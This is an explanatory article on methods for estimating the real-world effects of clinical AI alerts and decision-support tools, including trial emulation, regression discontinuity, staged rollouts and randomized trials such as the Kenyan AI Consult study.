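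A bigger concern is that the study included only patients with sepsis, but nobody knew at the time of the alert which patients had it. Including only patients who had not yet received antibiotics was reasonable, because clinicians did know that. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of these and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, so they did not confirm sepsis for most alerts.

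Selecting patients by their eventual diagnosis can bias the comparison if the response to the alert affects who gets the diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 alerts are confirmed and 1,000 are not, 100 patients die in each group, and confirmation has no effect on deaths. Confirming an alert leads to tests, so all the confirmed patients are diagnosed with sepsis. In the unconfirmed group, 200 patients with mild infections recover without a recorded sepsis diagnosis, so the analysis excludes them. Mortality is then 10% in the confirmed group and 12.5% in the unconfirmed group. The bias could also run the other way if prompt treatment prevented the organ damage required for the diagnosis, which would remove some successfully treated patients from the confirmed group. At the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied, TREWS issued alerts only after a sign of organ damage, which makes this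 second bias less likely there.

Clinicians may also have responded for reasons that the records did not capture. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at that hospital, who stressed what they learned by seeing the patient in person. One emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." Statistical adjustment based on the patient's record also can't account for what the record leaves out. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) notes that confounding may remain in the TREWS result because nobody randomized the clinicians' responses.

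*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) recommends that every emulation include an estimate of how much unmeasured confounding would overturn its result. A common measure is the E-value, calculated from the risk ratio (RR):

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For TREWS, RR is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.187), or 1.23, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if, after adjustment, it were linked to both a late or missing confirmation and death by risk ratios of about 1.8 each. Risk ratios of about 1.4 would be enough to make the confidence interval include zero. An unrecorded decision to give a dying patient only comfort care could easily have risk ratios that large.

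A target trial would include every patient at the moment of the alert, whether or not they later turned out to have sepsis, and would count deaths in the first three hours under both strategies. It would test prompt evaluation rather than prompt confirmation, because a trial can require clinicians to evaluate an alert within three hours but can't require them to agree with it. The patients without a prompt confirmation in the TREWS study may include some whose alerts nobody opened, some whose alerts doctors wrongly dismissed and some whose alerts doctors confirmed in the fourth hour, and these failures need different remedies.

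Even a perfect version of this emulation would estimate the benefit of a prompt response among patients with an alert, rather than the benefit of having TREWS. Mirugwe nevertheless calls the study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality. The study was prospective but not randomized, and its result is best read as evidence that prompt responses were associated with survival.

### How often emulations agree with trials

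The largest planned test of the method is RCT-DUPLICATE, which Wang and Schneeweiss reported in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). The researchers imitated 32 drug trials with records from three American insurance databases. They registered each protocol before analyzing the outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics.

The correlation between the emulated results and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would mean they lined up perfectly. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers made this split after seeing the results. Even when the correlation is high, single emulations can be seriously wrong. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the treatment lowered the rate of flare-ups (ratio 0.85), but the emulation suggested an increase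 (1.13).

The researchers estimated the results of two trials that were still under way. They predicted hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the published results were 0.98 and 1.28. These predictions are good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the analysis to fit a known answer. But the researchers chose all 32 trials because they looked possible to imitate, so the overall agreement is probably better than that of a typical emulation.

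*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a broader review, found weaker agreement. It compared 106 emulations with their trials and found a correlation of 0.58, rising to 0.83 among the 62 that imitated the trial design closely. The treatment was a drug in 99 of the 106 pairs and a medical device in only two. The review excluded behavioral and educational interventions as too dependent on context, so its findings are hard to apply to alerts, which work by changing what clinicians do.

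Earlier work on RCT-DUPLICATE found poorer agreement between emulations and trials when treatment started in a hospital, because insurance claims do not show drugs given there. This weakness may matter less for hospital alerts, because a hospital's own records show those drugs.

### The Oxford heart failure study

*Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested emulation on two treatments whose effects on survival were already known, using British primary care records linked to hospital and death data. The positive control, a treatment known to work, was beta-blockers, which improve survival in patients whose hearts pump weakly. The negative control was digoxin, which had no effect on mortality in its one large trial. A sound method should find a survival benefit for beta-blockers and none for digoxin.

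They imitated a new trial every month from 2010 to the start of 2015, comparing patients who started each drug with patients who did not. They adjusted for confounding in four ways. Two used a propensity score, a patient's estimated chance of receiving the drug, one to match similar patients and the other to weight patients. The third, targeted maximum likelihood estimation, models both treatment choice and the outcome. The fourth applied a deep learning model to each patient's full history. The table shows the ratios for death within two years, and values below 1 favor the drug.

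| Estimate | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Propensity score matching | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Propensity score weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Deep learning | 1.16 | 1.44 |

None of the methods found the benefit of beta-blockers, and all made digoxin look harmful. The confidence intervals for digoxin were well above 1, so a larger database would not have corrected the error. The emulation handled time zero properly, so the failure most likely came from confounding, because doctors prescribed the drugs for reasons that the records did not fully capture. Heart rate, for example, was missing for 58% of the beta-blocker group.

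A simulation supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues took the characteristics of real patients, simulated treatments and deaths with a true ratio of 0.61, and applied the same methods. With every confounder available, the estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.66. When the researchers hid two of the five confounders, the weighting estimate rose to 0.78 and the targeted maximum likelihood estimate to 0.75. Shishir Rao, a senior author, told the University of Oxford that computation cannot recover information that was never recorded.

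The albumin study was more successful, as adding confounders step by step brought its estimate into line with the randomized trials. Intensive care records include frequent vital signs and blood tests, so they probably capture more of what doctors base their decisions on than primary care records do. Doutreligne and colleagues also knew the trial results in advance, which makes it easier to recognize a good analysis. Someone evaluating an AI alert will usually have no trial to check against.

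### Reporting standards, and the lack of AI emulations

Readers can judge an emulation only if the researchers describe both the trial they imagined and how they imitated it. In a 2023 review of 200 emulations, 113 (57%) did not describe the protocol of the target trial and its emulation. The TARGET statement (Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial), published in 2025, is a reporting guideline meant to fix this. *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes* (2026) gives an example of such reporting in a table that sets each part of the hypothetical trial, including the blood potassium limit, beside the Chinese hospital data used to imitate it.

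Hansford and colleagues, some of whom lead the work on TARGET, say that it should not be used to measure a study's quality or risk of bias. The Oxford study shows that a team can report a careful design completely and still get the wrong answer. A useful report on an AI alert would also give the model version, the threshold and who could see the output.

No published trial emulation seems to treat a clinical AI tool as the exposure. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* (2025), a systematic review, found no emulations involving AI that interprets X-rays and lists this among possible future uses. In this field, AI is more often used to do the analysis. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026), for example, coordinates AI agents that carry out emulations on complex clinical databases.

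The shortage is understandable, since many hospitals don't record who saw an output and most software shows every alert. Gao and colleagues propose emulation as a next step for AI in acute care. They advise researchers to define the action an alert should trigger and to align time zero across the groups. A hospital that keeps a MedLog-style record would have the exact time of every alert, but it would still have to find out why clinicians responded to some alerts and not others, which is harder.

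## Alert thresholds and staged rollouts as natural experiments

The software's alert threshold and the date a hospital switches the software on can both determine which patients have an alert, regardless of clinicians' judgment. Clinicians' reasons for acting on an alert then matter much less. Researchers call these situations natural experiments because comparable groups form without randomization.

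### The jump at the threshold

Most alert software turns a continuous risk score into a yes-or-no decision. If the threshold is 65, a patient who reaches 65.2 triggers an alert and a patient who peaks at 64.8 doesn't, although the two are about equally ill. Regression discontinuity compares such patients. Researchers plot the outcome against the score, fit one line to the patients just below the threshold and another to those just above it, and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold:

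effect at the threshold = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r]

R is the patient's score, c is the threshold, and Y is 1 if the patient has the event and 0 otherwise, so E[Y | R = r] is the share of patients with score r who have the event. The first term is the value this share approaches as r falls toward c, and the second is the value it approaches as r rises toward c.

The lines are necessary because risk rises with the score. Suppose that without alerts the risk climbs steadily from 20% at a score of 58 to 27% at 65. An alert at 65 cuts the risk to 17%, and the risk then climbs to 24% at 72. The alert lowers risk by 10 percentage points, but if patients are spread evenly over the scores, those below the threshold have an average risk of 23.5% and those above it 20.5%, a difference of only 3 points.

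The gap equals the alert's effect only under certain conditions:

- The score alone decides who gets an alert.
- Without the alert, risk would change smoothly with the score.
- Nobody pushes scores across the line, as a nurse might by repeating a blood pressure reading to avoid an alarm.
- Nothing else starts at the same score.

Researchers can't test the second condition directly. *Impact of a non-contributory pension for older adults on hospitalisations and mortality*, the protocol for a Brazilian study that uses the method, recommends checking whether people's other characteristics change abruptly at the threshold and whether people bunch on one side of it.

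The method also works for simple flags. Laboratories mark a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) result as abnormal when it exceeds an upper limit, but the risk of prostate cancer is nearly the same just above the limit as just below it. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* therefore attributes a jump in follow-up tests at the limit to the flag.

To study an alert threshold as a natural experiment, a hospital needs the scores of patients who did not trigger an alert as well as those who did. The tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City did not log the lower scores, so nobody could use its records this way.

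### The Stanford deterioration alert

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, applied regression discontinuity to the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. The index combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the software sent the nurse and physician an alert to hold a huddle, a short discussion with a checklist of possible causes. The alert did not require any particular treatment.

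The study covered 9,938 patients in four general medical units. The main analysis used the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. The main outcome was an escalation of care, meaning a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiopulmonary arrest.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
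| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The conditions seem to hold. Scores did not bunch on either side of 65, and patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly there. The researchers also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated without sending alerts. Among these patients, escalations were 2.7 points higher just above the threshold (−3.7 to 9.1), so there was no sign of a benefit.

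The confidence interval for escalations is wide partly because only about 600 patients were just below the threshold and 350 just above it. If a quarter of them had an escalation, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The actual margin was almost 10, because the method estimates the height of each fitted line at its end, where fewer patients inform the estimate.

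Including patients further from the threshold adds data but makes the groups less alike. Gallo and colleagues tried ranges from 1 to 15 points and always found fewer escalations with the alert, but the interval around the estimate included zero once the range exceeded 9 points. More data normally narrows the interval, so the estimated benefit probably shrank as the range widened. The study is reasonable evidence that the alert reduces escalations, but weak evidence of the size of the reduction.

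The result also applies only to patients with scores of about 65. An alert may add nothing for a patient at 90, who probably looks ill to everyone, and a patient at 30 has little risk to reduce. Stanford's news article, Armitage's *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (2024), describes a "10.4% decrease" among the 963 patients. The decrease is 10.4 percentage points, and it is estimated for patients at the threshold, not averaged over all 963.

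The study can't rule out that the huddle produced the result, because the alert and the huddle started at the same score and the estimate combines their effects. Ron Li, the senior author, told Armitage that the alert triggers "basically a conversation that otherwise may not have happened." Similar conversations about patients whom nurses were worried about might have worked as well without AI. Escalations also depend partly on clinicians' decisions. A team that has just discussed a patient may see less need to call the rapid response team, which would lower the count even if the patient were no healthier. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether patients did better.

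### Models and thresholds that change

Stanford kept its threshold at 65, but hospitals often move thresholds and retrain models. If a model is retrained between March and September, two patients with the same score in those months may differ because different models scored them. Retraining also uses earlier patients' outcomes, so one patient's treatment can affect whether a later patient gets an alert, which ordinary regression discontinuity assumes doesn't happen.

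Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose running each patient's data through every version of the model and threshold used so far. This gives each patient a set of scores, which they call counterfactual risks. Patients with similar sets are comparable whenever they arrived, provided that expected outcomes change smoothly with the whole set of scores. The method has three steps:

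1. Model the outcome from the set of scores, with separate curves for treated and untreated patients.
2. Predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.
3. Average the differences, giving the most weight to patients whose current score is near the threshold.

The researchers tested the method on simulated patients. In one simulation, a heart disease prevention program had room for 30% of patients, so the threshold for referral rose from a ten-year risk of 10% to about 18%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true effect was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the model was regularly recalibrated. It estimated an effect of 13.2 points on cardiovascular events when the true effect was 9.0, although the interval (3.9 to 22.5) included the true value.

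Changes in the alert threshold over time can help estimate the effect of a referral, because a patient with a 12% risk gets a referral when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 15%. However, this compares earlier patients with later ones and assumes that usual care and the mix of patients stay the same. If care improved in the meantime, the estimated effect of the referral could include that improvement. The hospital would also need to have kept every version of its model.

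### Before and after the switch-on date

When a hospital switches software on for everyone, individual doctors don't choose who is exposed. But patients treated before and after the switch may differ, and so may the rest of their care.

*Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) compared 35,688 patients scanned at 27 English hospitals before FFR-CT was available with 54,865 scanned afterwards. FFR-CT is software that estimates from a heart scan whether a narrowed artery is restricting blood flow. Doctors used it for only 7,863 of the later patients. These patients were older and had more heart disease than the rest, so comparing the two periods was better than comparing patients with and without FFR-CT.

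Over two years, 3.2% of the earlier patients and 2.9% of the later ones died, a hazard ratio of 0.92. After adjustment for age and existing illnesses, the hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.93 to 1.08), so the apparent benefit came from differences between the patients. The share of patients who had an invasive angiogram that did not lead to a stent or bypass fell from 8.7% to 7.3%, and adjustment hardly changed that result. Adjusted heart attack rates were 18% higher in the later group, but a second analysis that matched similar patients found no significant difference.

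The pandemic could also explain some of the fall in angiograms. The scans ran until December 2020, so many of the later patients had their follow-up while hospitals were postponing planned procedures. The pandemic would not explain the slight rise in stents and bypasses, which suggests that doctors were choosing patients for angiograms more accurately.

*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (2026) covers 970 Swedish patients who had a thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a brain artery. The median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning to use the software, and was 35 afterwards. The software explains such an abrupt fall better than gradual improvement does, but another change made at the same time could also explain it.

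Some rollouts change how hospitals use AI they already have. In *CATalyze-AI*, a study of stroke referrals, the hospitals already had the software. In November 2023, specialists at the main stroke center began to see its results for patients at smaller hospitals, and a new protocol encouraged them to consider transfers based on those results. A before-and-after comparison would estimate the combined effect of sharing the results and introducing the protocol.

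### Adding a control group

Hospitals without the software can show what would probably have changed anyway. The simplest calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts their change from the change at the hospitals that have it:

effect = (after − before, with the software) − (after − before, without it)

The largest recent example is from England. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates doubled at the 26 hospitals that evaluated stroke-imaging software. The Independent also gives the rates for hospitals that did not use the software.

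| Hospitals | Thrombectomy rate before | Thrombectomy rate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 2.3% | 4.6% | 2.3 points |
| Without it | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0 point |

Subtracting one rise from the other leaves 1.3 points for the software. This assumes that, without it, both groups would have gained the same number of points. If both rates would instead have grown by the same proportion, the first group would have reached 3.7%, which leaves 0.9 points. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, 2025) uses a proportional comparison and finds that the odds of thrombectomy grew by a factor 1.24 times as large at the evaluation hospitals as at the others (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). On either assumption, much of the doubling would probably have happened without the software.

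Another possible explanation is that the hospitals with the software were already improving faster or hiring more specialists at the same time. New comparisons will be harder because NHS England extended AI tools to all stroke centers in summer 2024.

A control group also adds uncertainty. CHARTwatch, a Canadian system, warns staff when patients on general medicine wards are deteriorating. Kosmidis and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.74 for deaths outside palliative care in a before-and-after comparison. With specialist wards as a control group, the ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24, which is compatible with anything from a halving of these deaths to an increase of about a quarter.

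The control group must also be unaffected by the software. Another study in the review, of 396,466 patient messages, tested a model that moved urgent messages to the front of nurses' queues. These messages reached a nurse a median of 9 minutes sooner than messages the model scored as less urgent during business hours, and 21 minutes sooner at other times. As with reordered scans, part of that difference may be because moving urgent messages forward delayed the others.

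A 2025 study of American nursing homes compared 94 that had added an AI feature to their records system with 124 that used the same system without it. Sixteen of 18 quality measures improved more in the first group, but the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand on only 11 of these. Major falls, one of the 11, decreased by 9% (95% confidence interval 1% to 17%). Even where earlier trends were similar, the homes that added the feature may also have made other improvements.

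### The staged rollout at Kaiser Permanente

When a health system introduces software one hospital at a time, researchers can at each stage compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. This helps separate the software's effect from shocks that affect every hospital, such as a bad flu season.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a staged rollout at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. The software estimated each ward patient's risk of death or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and raised an alert when that risk reached 8%. Remote nurses reviewed each alert and called a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician.

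The researchers retrospectively calculated scores for patients at hospitals where the program had not started, including everyone from the year before the first launch. The comparison group was the patients whose scores would have triggered an alert. This works like a silent alert, except that nobody ran the software at the time.

| | Program active | Program not yet active |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitalizations that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
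| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for severity of illness, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Since only 8% of hospitalizations reached the threshold, this amounted to 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. These figures come from one insured population treated between 2015 and 2019, so they don't predict what a newer system would achieve elsewhere.

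Surprisingly, the researchers found no clinically significant differences between the two groups in vital-sign measurements, therapies or changes to care directives, although patients in the program were less likely to die without a referral for palliative care. They could not establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when. The study therefore supports a link between the program and survival but leaves the steps between them largely unexplained.

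Escobar and colleagues could not exclude the possibility that a broad change in the hospitals' culture, rather than the program, saved the patients. However, 30-day mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence against this explanation. A general improvement in care should have helped them too, unless it was limited to the sickest patients. The order of the rollout is another weakness because only the first three hospitals went in random order. The other 16 followed an order based on operations and geography, so a hospital's turn could have coincided with other changes there. Trials that randomize the order of a rollout address this problem.

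### Interrupted time series

Some hospitals switch software on everywhere at once and have no control group. If they have enough earlier data, researchers can extend the old trend past the switch-on date and compare it with what happened. In its basic form, an interrupted time series fits this equation to monthly results:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D

Y is the outcome in month t, T is the month the software started, and D is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

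An outcome's level can change when a tool is introduced without a lasting change in its trend. A South Korean study in Kosmidis and colleagues' review tested software that predicts which patients will fall in 12 hospital units, some of which served as controls. The fall rate dropped when the software was introduced, but its trend showed no lasting change and injuries did not decrease.

The evaluation of COMPOSER, a sepsis model used in two American emergency departments, had no control hospital, so it used 705 days of earlier data to forecast what would have happened without the model, adjusting for seasons and other confounders. Mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than the forecast.

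Another event around the same date, such as a staff training campaign, could explain a change in a series like this. The alerts may also have changed which patients received a sepsis diagnosis, which is also a problem in the TREWS study.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in clinical use, four of which reported fewer deaths. Of those four, the studies of the Kaiser Permanente program, COMPOSER and TREWS were not randomized.

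## Randomised trials and the shrinking of effects along the chain

A randomised trial removes most of the doubts about confounding that a natural experiment leaves. If chance decides which clinicians or patients get the AI, the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in things nobody recorded, such as a doctor's reasons for worrying about a patient. But a trial estimates the average effect across everyone in it, and AI advice changes the care of only some of them.

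### Randomizing clinicians, patients or alerts

| What chance decides | What the trial estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which clinicians have the AI | The effect of giving a clinician the AI for every patient | There are few clinicians, and patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes |
| For which patients clinicians see the AI's output | The effect of showing the output for one patient | Clinicians may apply what they learn from one patient to the next |
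| Which single alerts appear | The effect of an alert on the next decision | One patient may have both visible and hidden alerts, so a later outcome belongs to neither |

Clinicians' use of AI changes with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people's decisions, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 addressed this change. Suppose an alert prevents 10 errors per 100 decisions at first, but only 4 once clinicians have seen it for every patient and begun to ignore it. In a trial that shows the alert for a random half of patients, clinicians would tire of it less, and the benefit might settle at 7, which is more than the 4 that a hospital would get by switching the alert on for everyone.

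Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures these changes. Some clinicians always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Comparing long-standing users with new users shows the effect of habit, and comparing clinicians who have just lost the AI with those who never had it shows whether using it improved or weakened their own skills. The design needs more clinicians than a simple comparison of those with and without the AI, and the simple comparison is still more efficient for estimating the overall effect.

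### How contamination arises

Contamination occurs when the AI also influences the care of the control group, and it usually makes a useful tool look weaker. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. The software checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them of possible errors with a green, yellow or red signal. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which the first signal was red for at least one part of the visit fell from 45% to 35% over eleven weeks. It stayed at 45% to 50% among their colleagues, for whom the software ran silently. This suggests that clinicians learned from the tool. If the researchers had randomised patients rather than clinicians, the clinicians would have taken their better habits into visits without the AI.

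When a trial randomizes clinicians, they can still talk to colleagues or consult a chatbot on their own phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match how the AI's influence could spread.

Researchers can also measure contamination. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomized physicians at a large Chinese hospital into two groups, then offered a random half of the first group's patients a chatbot to use before their appointment. Patients without the chatbot received similar care in both groups, so the physicians had apparently not changed their general practice. However, only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, or fewer than one in ten of the first group's patients. A more popular tool might have influenced the physicians more.

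### Why researchers analyze patients as assigned

In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count every patient in their randomly assigned group, whether or not anyone followed the advice. Comparing only the followers with the control group would bring back confounding, because people who follow advice differ from those who don't.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial, by Hill and colleagues, of software that picks out people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, for testing. Doctors diagnosed it or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the AI group and 4.93% of those in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those in the AI group who took the test, the rate was 9.41%. The near doubling from 4.93% to 9.41% may overstate the software's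 effect, because people who took the test may have had more symptoms than those who did not, and the control group includes both people who would have taken it and people who would not.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, at all 16 Penda clinics. They randomized 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two had AI Consult in their record system, and 51 used the same system without it. The officers could ignore the advice, and the researchers offered no incentive to follow it.

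The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. At least two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, reviewed each reported event.

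| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks, so the result is compatible with anything from 45% fewer failures to 8% more.

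The analysis left out 254 patients who were treated by more than one officer from the same group. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept them, but they were split almost evenly between the groups. The patients the assistants could not reach are a slightly greater concern, because there were 61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group, in a trial with only 196 failures.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

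The crude odds ratio, calculated directly from the table, is 1.08, which slightly favors care without the AI, while the adjusted odds ratio favors the AI. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the uneven spread of patients among the clinics probably caused it. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failures are rare | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
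| Clinic B, where failures are common | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 90 of 4,500 (2.0%) | 108 of 4,500 (2.4%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The real trial was similarly unbalanced, because randomisation evened out the number of officers in each group but not where they saw their patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the crude comparison would be biased against AI Consult. Differences between officers could have caused the same bias. Agweyu and colleagues report odds ratios for each clinic but not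 the numbers of failures, which would settle the question.

The adjusted result is the better guide, but it doesn't show that the AI worked. The estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 are not independent confirmations.

### Better notes and similar prescriptions

The Kenyan physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). All three differences were highly statistically significant.

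Prescriptions barely differed between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 76% of those in the AI group and 79% of those in the control group received antibiotics. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55), and there was no clear difference in malaria drugs or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the ratings of the notes because some covered very few patients; only 59 in the whole trial received a malaria drug. A moderate improvement in prescribing could have gone undetected.

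The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult checks officers' notes and flags what is missing, and the record system let officers copy parts of its suggestions into their notes. The raters saw only the notes. The academic reviewers in the Nigerian study also saw only notes, and they were more impressed by AI advice than were the physicians who had examined the patients.

Some good advice had no effect because officers didn't follow it. The physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

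### The earlier study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues' study, which covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, had looked more promising. Penda rolled the tool out as a quality improvement project but assigned clinicians at random within each clinic, which made the comparison more like a trial. Physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

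Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis. The blinding limits how far this could have influenced the ratings. Two physicians reading the same note agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

Most of the benefit appeared after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the AI in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13% lower in the following seven weeks. The later trial did not include this coaching and feedback, so it tested something closer to the software alone. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of its control group had probably used AI Consult shortly before. They may have remembered what they had learned,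 which would make the tool look less useful.

The two studies agree about patient outcomes. In the earlier one, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the AI, and that the tool reduced this share by about 7 percentage points. Even if the 0.5-point difference in patients' reports is real, it is a small fraction of the reduction in treatment errors.

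### The arithmetic of dilution

Effects shrink along the causal chain because each link affects only some of the patients who reached the previous one. In a hypothetical example, clinicians have an AI system available for 10,000 visits, and treatment would fail for 2% of patients without it.

| Step | Visits |
|---|---|
| All visits with the AI | 10,000 |
| The advice is relevant (30%) | 3,000 |
| The advice changes the decision (25% of those) | 750 |
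| The change prevents a failure (risk falls by 2 percentage points) | 15 |

The average effect is 0.30 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.15 percentage points, so the AI reduces failures from 200 to 185. A 2-point reduction for each changed decision may be too high for primary care. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients there have conditions that get better without treatment.

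The number of patients a trial needs in each group is approximately:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average risk in the two groups and d is the difference between them. The 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. It rounds up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 15.7. In the example, the risks are 2% and 1.85%, so p is 0.01925 and d is 0.0015:

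n = 16 × 0.01925 × 0.98075 ÷ 0.0015² ≈ 134,000 per group

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes only about 2,400 patients per group.

Randomizing clinicians further raises the number of patients needed, because patients of the same clinician are not fully independent. The Kenyan researchers allowed for 50% more patients, assuming about 90 per officer. On the same assumptions, the trial in the example would need about 400,000 patients and 4,500 officers. Penda's clinics see about 400,000 patients a year but have only about 100 officers, and each additional patient per officer adds less information than the one before.

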